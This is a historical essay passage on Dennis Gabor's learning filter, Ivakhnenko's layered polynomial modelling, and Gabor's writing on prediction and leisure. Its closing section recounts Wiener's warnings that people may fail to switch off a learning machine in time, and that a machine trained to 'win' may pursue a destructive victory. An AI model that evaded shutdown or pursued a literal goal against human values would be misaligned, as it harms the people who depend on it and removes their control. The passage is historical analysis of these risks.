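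The order of the polynomial can double with each layer, while the calculations stay small. A complete fourth-order polynomial in 18 inputs has 7,315 terms, so fitting it means solving 7,315 simultaneous equations. Ivakhnenko's method can reach fourth order in two layers. The 18 inputs form 153 pairs in the first layer, and if the method keeps 18 of the results, those form another 153 pairs in the second. Each pair requires solving a set of six equations, which makes 306 sets in all. Since the work of solving equations grows roughly as the cube of their number, this takes about one six-millionth of the work. The finished model has at most 18 coefficients, because it consists of one second-layer polynomial and the two first-layer polynomials that supply its inputs.

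Ivakhnenko's method selects combinations according to how well they predict, so the engineer no longer has to choose the terms in advance, as Gabor's machine required.

Part B is the second record that guards against fitting noise. On part A, a new layer can never do worse than the one before, because a small polynomial can always pass on one of its inputs unchanged. On part B, the error eventually stops falling and begins to rise. With noisier data, this tends to happen sooner, and the chosen model tends to be simpler. However, part B is no longer a fair test of the finished model, because the best of 153 candidates probably did well partly by luck. An unbiased estimate of the error requires a third set of data.

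Building in layers can miss a rule that depends on three inputs together. Suppose the target is x₁x₂x₃ and the inputs again vary independently and symmetrically around zero. With x₁ and x₂ fixed, the target is as likely to be positive as negative, depending on x₃, and the same is true for any other pair. A small polynomial of two inputs therefore can't predict the target. Every polynomial in the first layer has coefficients close to zero, so the layer passes nothing useful to the next. Gabor's machine would have found the rule easily if the engineer had included the x₁x₂x₃ term.

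### Later uses, and what they owe to Gabor

By 1971 Ivakhnenko had trained models with eight layers, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber counts Ivakhnenko's method among the first forms of deep learning. The method remains in use, and free versions exist for the programming languages R and Python. In 2017 Rita Yi Man Li and colleagues used it to forecast stock indices and the prices of property investment trusts. They reported that it forecast better than several standard statistical methods and an ordinary neural network. That year, Takao and colleagues used a version with feedback to analyze brain scans.

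These models derive from Gabor's polynomial through Ivakhnenko, who took it as his starting point, but their training owes less to Gabor. He fixed the terms and adjusted their coefficients one at a time, whereas Ivakhnenko fitted many small models and kept those that performed best on separate data. Users of Ivakhnenko's method credit Gabor with a principle they call "freedom of decision choice", which recommends keeping several candidates at each stage instead of committing to one. But they cite Gabor's *Perspectives of Planning*, from 1971, so the citation does not show that the principle shaped the original method of 1968.

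## What the work may have taught Gabor about machine intelligence

*Perspectives of Planning* belonged to Gabor's second career, as a writer on the future of society. In *Dennis Gabor*, his biographical note for the Nobel Foundation, Gabor (1971) dated this interest to 1958, four years after he proposed the learning filter. He was therefore thinking about how technology would affect people while his group was building a machine that learned. He later wrote *Inventing the Future* (1963), *Innovations* (1970) and *The Mature Society* (1972).

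The dates in *Dennis Gabor F.R.S*, an Imperial College Archives catalogue of his papers, show that the two kinds of work overlapped closely.

| Date | Work |
|---|---|
| November 1958 | Article with his brother André on entropy as a measure of social and economic freedom |
| March 1959 | Inaugural lecture, "Electronic Inventions and Their Impact on Civilization" |
| October 1960 | Talk, "Inventing the Future" |
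| November 1960 | Talk, "Leisure in a Prosperous Society" |
| December 1960 | Engineers discuss the learning filter in London |
| May 1961 | Draft of "The Dimensions of Consciousness" |
| July 1961 | The learning filter paper appears; draft of an essay on prophecies and predictions |
| July 1962 | Talk to programmers, "The Future of Computers" |
| 1963 | *Inventing the Future* |

### The lecture and the chapter on consciousness

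The best evidence of a connection is Gabor's inaugural lecture of 3 March 1959, which covered both subjects. Wiener cited it for Gabor's learning method and his multiplier. According to *Gabor, Dennis* (2018), a scholarly biography, *Inventing the Future* expanded on themes from the lecture, and the magazine *Encounter* published a shortened version of the lecture in 1960. The book's main subjects were overpopulation, nuclear weapons and the "leisure society", in which machines would leave most people with little work to do.

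By 1959, Gabor believed that a machine could learn a nonlinear rule from examples and that electronic inventions were changing civilization. Wiener used only the engineering, so his citations do not show how Gabor connected these beliefs. Gabor may have presented the learning filter as a sign of what was coming, or simply as his current project. Wiener also did not report any limit that Gabor placed on what such machines could do.

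In May 1961, two months before the learning filter paper appeared, Gabor dated his draft of "The Dimensions of Consciousness", a four-page chapter for *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), an anthology of unfinished ideas edited by the statistician I. J. Good. A chapter on consciousness need not be about machines, and a machine can learn without being conscious, so the title and date are no evidence that Gabor thought his filter had anything like a mind, or that he mentioned it in the chapter.

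In his Nobel biography, Gabor put "learning" in quotation marks when he listed the machine among his projects. He may have meant that adjusting 94 coefficients was learning only in a limited sense. He may also have been marking a technical term for general readers.

### What computers could not predict

Gabor stated his view of computers most clearly in *Inventing the Future*. The book is also the source of a saying usually credited to the computer scientist Alan Kay, that the best way to predict the future is to invent it. *Dennis Gabor?* (2012), which investigates the saying's origin, locates the original passage on page 207 of the American edition. Javed's *Invent the Future* (2019) quotes the passage at length.

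Gabor wrote that rational thinking could not predict the future, even with "any conceivable electronic computors". It could only "map out the probability space as it appears at the present", meaning the range of possible futures and how likely each one is.

He gave two reasons why such a map goes out of date. First, time passes and one of the possible states becomes real. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow will need a new forecast tomorrow, whether or not it rains. Second, technological and social inventions keep adding possibilities, for good or evil. Gabor thought the range of possibilities had become incomparably larger since the Industrial Revolution.

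Gabor's learning filter took in a new sample before each output, so it could handle the passage of time, but it could not handle inventions, because they can change the statistics it was trained on.

Suppose a series has mean zero, an average square of 1, and an average product of 0.8 between neighbouring samples. The best predictor that uses only the latest sample multiplies it by 0.8, and its mean-square error is 0.36. If the average product then changes to −0.8, high values tend to follow low ones, and the old predictor's error rises to 2.92, almost three times the error from predicting zero every time. Retraining brings the error back to 0.36, but only after someone has recorded enough samples of the changed series.

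An invention can cause a worse problem. A machine trained to predict candle sales before the electric light would have had no input for light bulbs, and no past record could have shown how they would affect those sales.

This parallel between the filter and the book is an interpretation. Gabor did not mention the learning filter in the passage, and what he wrote about computers does not describe the filter very well. The filter produced a single value, at best an average over the possible futures, whereas a computer that mapped those futures would have to give the probability of each.

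Gabor also wrote that the mental processes behind inventions were still mysterious and "rational but not logical", meaning that they were not deductive. This does not rule out inventive machines, though it is sometimes read as a statement about the limits of computers. His own machine also worked without deduction, since it learned from examples, but it was uninventive because it could not add to the 94 terms that an engineer had chosen.

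Gabor's argument about prediction does not depend on whether machines can invent. If they can, they will also add to the range of possible futures, and any map of those futures will go out of date even faster.

In the book, Gabor also reserved some decisions for people. *Inventing the Future* (1971), a summary of the book in the journal *Management Decision*, reported that how people shape the future is largely a matter of free human choice and "not the business of machines". That choice belonged to inspired humanists, poets and writers, and scientists and psychologists had no special claim to it. This view is about who ought to decide, so it would hold even if machines became very good at predicting the results of each choice.

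### The claim about three parameters

In 1978, one reader of the 1961 paper described three independent parameters as the apparent limit of human intelligence and suggested that a filter of Gabor's kind could predict and control systems that needed more. He cited Gabor, Wilby and Woodcock, but it is unclear from his wording whether they had proposed the limit or only the filter. Their abstract does not mention such a limit, so the attribution remains unconfirmed.

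Three is a reasonable guess at how many quantities people can picture at once. A curve shows how a result depends on one quantity, and a surface shows how it depends on two. For three, most people need a series of surfaces, and beyond that pictures are little help.

A person can follow the procedure Gabor's machine used without picturing the whole problem, and a patient operator could have made the same adjustments by hand, as Adaline's operator did. The machine's advantage was speed. A run through 5,000 samples requires calculating 470,000 terms. At ten seconds per term, a person would need 54 days of nonstop work, while the machine took ten seconds for the whole run.

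The machine's 18 inputs could represent fewer than 18 independent parameters. If the signal is a steady tone of known frequency, any two neighbouring samples generally determine all the others, so 18 samples contain only two independent parameters. The series in which each value x is followed by 4x − 4x² has just one, its starting value, yet it looks random. How hard a system is for people to predict therefore depends on the form of its rule as well as on the number of parameters.

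If people really were limited to three parameters, a machine like Gabor's could outperform them on many practical problems, such as running a chemical plant. People could then check its predictions only by testing them on new records, because they would not understand the system. The machine would still be superior only in a narrow sense, because people would have chosen its inputs, terms and target. People would also set the criteria for a solution if the filter were part of an "intelligence amplifier", as the 1978 writer imagined. This was Ashby's name for a machine that searches many possible solutions for one that meets them.

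Samuel's checkers program, which could beat its own author, is much better evidence that a machine of that period could exceed human ability.

### Did the machine influence his ideas?

The case for influence rests mainly on the 1959 lecture and on timing. Gabor spoke about leisure to the British Council of Social Service on 10 November 1960, 26 days before engineers met to discuss his machine. *Inventing the Future* came out two years after the paper. Someone who had spent years trying to predict signals from their past values would have had good reason to ask whether society could be predicted in the same way.

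In the month the paper appeared, Gabor drafted an essay for *Encounter*, "Oedipus, Macbeth and Mary: Prophesies, Predictions and Survival". Oedipus and Macbeth both help to bring about what the prophecies foretell. A filter's prediction normally does not affect the signal, but a forecast about society can change what people do. Gabor may have noticed this difference because he had built a predictor, although the title shows only that he was thinking about Sophocles and Shakespeare.

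It is doubtful that the machine was the main source of his ideas. His interest in how society should be run predated the filter. The Imperial College catalogue includes a typescript titled "That Britain Would be Better Governed by Technicians", apparently from January 1945. Throughout the 1950s, he and his brother published joint papers on mathematics and social science. Their 1958 article applied entropy, a measure of uncertainty from physics and communication theory, to social freedom. His later language about a "probability space" could just as easily have come from that work as from the learning filter.

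His biographer names other influences, of whom Aldous Huxley was one of the greatest. Gabor also drew on Julian Huxley and Charles Galton Darwin for his fears about overpopulation. Neither overpopulation nor nuclear weapons had much to do with machines that learn. Ordinary automation was enough to explain his worry about leisure, since a factory can replace workers with machines that don't learn.

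Gabor's own account also counts against a strong influence. In his Nobel biography, he listed the learning machine between a spectroscope and a flat television tube. He described his interest in industrial civilization separately, attributed it to a "serious mismatch" between technology and social institutions, and did not connect it to the learning filter.

The machine is more likely to have influenced Gabor's writing about prediction than his other writing, because the resemblance there is fairly specific. But any engineer who knew Wiener's theory already knew that a predictor fails when the signal's statistics change, so Gabor did not need to build a machine to learn this.

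### Wiener's fear and Gabor's

Wiener drew a much more alarming lesson from learning machines. In the chapter of *Cybernetics* that discusses Gabor's methods, he argued that people can turn off a machine effectively only if they know when the danger point has come, and that having built the machine does not guarantee that they will know. He was answering the common assurance that learning machines pose no new danger because people can turn them off.

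His first reason was that Samuel's defeat by his own program implied that a maker may fail to foresee what a machine will do. His second was that modern digital machines worked so fast that people might not have time to notice the signs of danger and think them through. Learning also made a machine harder to anticipate. Wiener pointed out that an opponent who finds a trick that beats a fixed chess program can use it every time, but the trick will eventually stop working against a program that learns.

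Wiener also worried that learning machines would follow instructions too literally. He compared them to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants three wishes. A father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son, who has been killed by machinery at work. Wiener applied this comparison to a machine trained on war games to win a nuclear war. He warned that unless the games scored victory by the values people really held, the machine could pursue a "victory" that was in fact destruction.

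Gabor's filter could minimize its error and still fail to do what the engineer wanted, as one of Wiener's own problems shows. Suppose an engineer wants to hit an aeroplane that is equally likely to swerve 100 metres left or 100 metres right. Predicting that it will go straight on gives a mean-square error of 10,000 square metres, while always predicting left gives 20,000. A filter trained to minimize the mean-square error will therefore aim straight ahead and miss every time, even though always aiming left would hit the plane half the time.

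The filter itself gave little cause for Wiener's fear about turning machines off. Its output was just a voltage, so it could do harm only if someone connected it to something dangerous, such as a gun.

Gabor's main worry about machines was that they would work well and leave people with nothing to do. The Imperial College catalogue includes four works from 1960 to 1965 with "leisure" in the title. Loss of control over machines was not among the three great threats in *Inventing the Future*. He may have come closer to Wiener's concern in a 1967 talk called "The Dangers of Automatism", but the title could just as well refer to people who behave like automata.

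Gabor was still writing about leisure in *The Mature Society*. Kirkus Reviews (1972) reported that he feared complete security would "create unbearable boredom" and bring out the worst in people. He proposed preserving effort and hardship by separating work from production and greatly enlarging the service sector. Maddox (1972), in *Doomwatching in the leisure age*, found the book gloomy, although Gabor called himself an optimist. Gabor saw no point in being mesmerized by remote threats such as the exhaustion of raw materials.

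Gabor thought technology had become dangerous, but he blamed human nature more than machines. In his 1971 Nobel banquet speech, he counted computers among the great advances since Alfred Nobel's time. He said civilization needed wise social institutions to protect it from "the fighting animal in man".
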